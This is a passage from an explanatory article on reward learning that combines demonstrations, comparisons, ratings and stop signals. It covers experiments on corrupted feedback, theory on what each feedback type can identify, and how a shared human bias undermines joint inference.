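| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The mix was clearly better on the cliff and trap grids, and the learned rewards suggest why. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left much of the grid uncertain. Comparisons covered more ground but sometimes gave high rewards to squares that the robot merely passed through often. Ratings located the goal, and stops marked the dangerous areas.

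Averaging separately trained reward models did much worse than MAVRL. Averaging scored 94.1 on the sparse grid, but only 54.9 on the cliff grid, 47.3 on the trap grid and 59.9 in LunarLander. On the cliff grid, it scored lower than three of the four feedback types did alone. MAVRL did about as well as a more exact method of computing the posterior, which took roughly 30 times as long on the grids.

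Good policies again did not require accurate rewards. Baur and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, ignoring differences, such as scale, that don't affect the best policy. On the cliff grid, the mix scored 100 even though its reward was 0.48 from the true one (zero is a perfect match). On the sparse grid, comparisons and ratings together gave the most accurate reward of any combination, but the resulting policy scored only 82.3.

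In these tests, the mix had more feedback in total than any single type. Baur and colleagues therefore ran an equal-budget test, in which every combination got 64 pieces of feedback, or 256 in LunarLander. For each combination, a search looked for the best way to divide the budget between types:

| Environment | Best single type | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations, ratings) | 61.9 |
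| Sparse grid | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations, ratings) | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons, ratings) | 46.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations, ratings) | 112.4 |

In Acrobot and CartPole, every combination scored above 97. On the grids, one informative type often beat a mix, because each piece of a less informative type used up part of the budget, but two well-chosen types could do better than one. The mix of all four could have come close to the best pair by giving almost none of the budget to the other two types, so its low scores partly reflect how hard it was to find a good way to divide the budget. The search used the true reward to judge each division, which a designer with real users couldn't do.

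Many of the differences on the grids are uncertain, with standard errors of around 10 points on the cliff and sparse grids. The test also counts a demonstration and a rating as one piece of feedback each, although a demonstration may take a person far longer to give.

### One bad demonstration

A mix might still be worth its cost if it protected the system against unreliable feedback. To test this, Baur and colleagues corrupted one type at a time without telling the model. For comparisons, the model assumed a β of 5 when the true value was 0.01, which is almost random choice. For demonstrations, it assumed 10 when the true value was 0.1. They added noise to the ratings and made the simulated person much slower to stop the robot than the model assumed. The table shows how much of its original performance the full mix kept:

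| Corrupted type | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Demonstrations | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| Ratings | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | 100% | 90% | 105% |
| All four | 43% | 50% | 56% |

Combining feedback types protected the system well against corrupted comparisons, ratings and stops. On the sparse grid, a system that learned only from comparisons kept just 25% of its performance when those comparisons were corrupted.

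Bad demonstrations did far more damage, even though each grid had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. With demonstrations corrupted, the mix scored 38 on the cliff grid, 50 on the sparse grid and 73 on the trap grid. Uncorrupted comparisons and ratings alone had scored 92, 82 and 90, so the system would have done better without the bad demonstrations.

The assumed β of 10 is one likely reason, since Ghosal and colleagues showed that overestimating β gives mistakes far too much influence. Averaging within each feedback type may also have given the single demonstration too much weight. A calibration task could have shown that this demonstrator was close to random.

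### What each type can settle

Combining feedback types would be less useful if people gave unlimited feedback and made no mistakes. Larian and colleagues analysed this case for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They proved that comparisons narrow down the reward more than demonstrations, corrections or stops do, because a person can compare any two trajectories. A demonstration or correction shows only that one trajectory is better than others with the same starting point, and a stop gives information only about the rest of one trajectory. Adding these types to a complete set of comparisons would reveal nothing new about the reward.

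The order changes when feedback is scarce. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the reward the most, because each demonstration adds many constraints while each piece of the other types adds only one. The case for mixing types therefore depends on feedback being limited or on the types having different errors.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that two sources of feedback together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either one alone if each rules out some reward functions that the other allows. But most sources from the same environment seem to leave similar ambiguity, so the paper suggests collecting feedback in several environments.

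Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback from one environment may not be enough to infer the reward. In a room without a vase, for example, no type of feedback can show how bad breaking one would be. Their algorithm first picks environments that together reveal as much as possible about the reward, then picks feedback within them. It left no regret on new layouts of a simple grid world and almost none on new layouts of a grid with lava. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left some regret in both.

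The best feedback type also depended on how the system chose its questions. When it chose them at random in the lava grid, stops worked better than comparisons. The stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. In all these tests, a teacher who knew the true reward gave perfect feedback, so the results show the most that feedback could reveal.

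### When types contradict each other

Joint inference can go badly wrong if the models of the person are inaccurate. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may be trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A system that models neither possibility will treat her words and her behavior as strong evidence for contradictory preferences.

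Suppose Alice might also want soup, which she has never mentioned or chosen, and the three foods are equally likely beforehand. The likelihoods might be:

| What she wants | What she said | What she ate | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 16% |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 16% |
| Soup | 0.02 | 0.02 | 67% |

The system infers that she probably wants soup, because soup is the only option that neither model rates as almost impossible. If each model included a 10% chance that her words or actions were unrelated to what she wants, toast and cake would be far more likely than soup.

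Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend considering a broader set of possible rewards when sources conflict. In one example, Alice's assistant has to choose between a 9-hour flight for $1, a 5-hour flight for $2, a 2-hour flight for $6 and a 1-hour flight for $9. She has asked for the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. The assistant should consider rewards that favour each of the four flights, including the two compromises, and ask her before it books.

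MIRD, the method from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, looks for rewards that fit behaviour in between what the two sources would lead to. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the remaining rewards should lead to it too, so that the system can act without asking about everything. In a small test environment, MIRD balanced caution and usefulness well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if both sources lead to the same wrong behaviour.

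### One bias in every type

Joint inference multiplies the likelihoods because it assumes that errors in different types of feedback are independent once the reward is known. This assumption may hold for noise such as a slip of the finger, but it often fails for a bias, because the same person gives all the feedback.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the owner is watching from an angle at which the robot seems to miss the rug. The penalty is equally likely to be 3 points or zero. From a good angle, each type of feedback points to the right penalty 90% of the time. From the bad angle, each points to no penalty 90% of the time, whatever the truth. The owner prefers the straight route in a comparison, rates it highly and doesn't press the off button, so all three types point to no penalty. The table shows the probability that there really is none:

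| Types that agree | Assuming independent errors | Allowing for a shared bad angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% |

The calculation in the last column treats the bias, b, as a shared unknown:

P(all feedback | r) = the sum over b of P(b) × P(comparison | r, b) × P(rating | r, b) × P(stop or no stop | r, b)

In this example, the errors are independent only once both the reward and the bias are known. The probability can't rise above 77% however many feedback types agree, because they would also agree if the owner had a bad view. A system that assumes independence would become almost certain, with no disagreement between feedback types to reveal its overconfidence.

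The experiments on combining feedback types don't cover this case. Baur and colleagues corrupted all four types at once, but with separate errors with no common direction. Metz and colleagues also used random noise. Baur and colleagues list real human feedback, with its systematic biases, as future work.

A person's choice of feedback type can also violate the independence assumption. If an owner hits the robot's off button when they could have corrected it calmly, that choice conveys urgency. Jeon and colleagues' framework can treat the choice of type as separate evidence, with its own β.

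A bias that affects only some types of feedback is easier to deal with. Mehta and Losey describe a person who can't reach across a table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal, but who can still compare two movements that reach it. They suggest that a robot could work out which types are biased while it learns the reward, but they did not build this. Disagreement between types alone shows only that at least one is wrong, as with Alice's toast and cake.

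Calibration tasks could show which type of feedback is wrong and whether the types share errors. A designer would ask the same person for several types of feedback on each task, then count how often the types are wrong together. If comparisons and ratings are each wrong 20% of the time, independent errors would coincide in about 4% of cases. If they coincide in 15%, the two types share most of their errors, and the system should count their agreement as little more than one piece of evidence.
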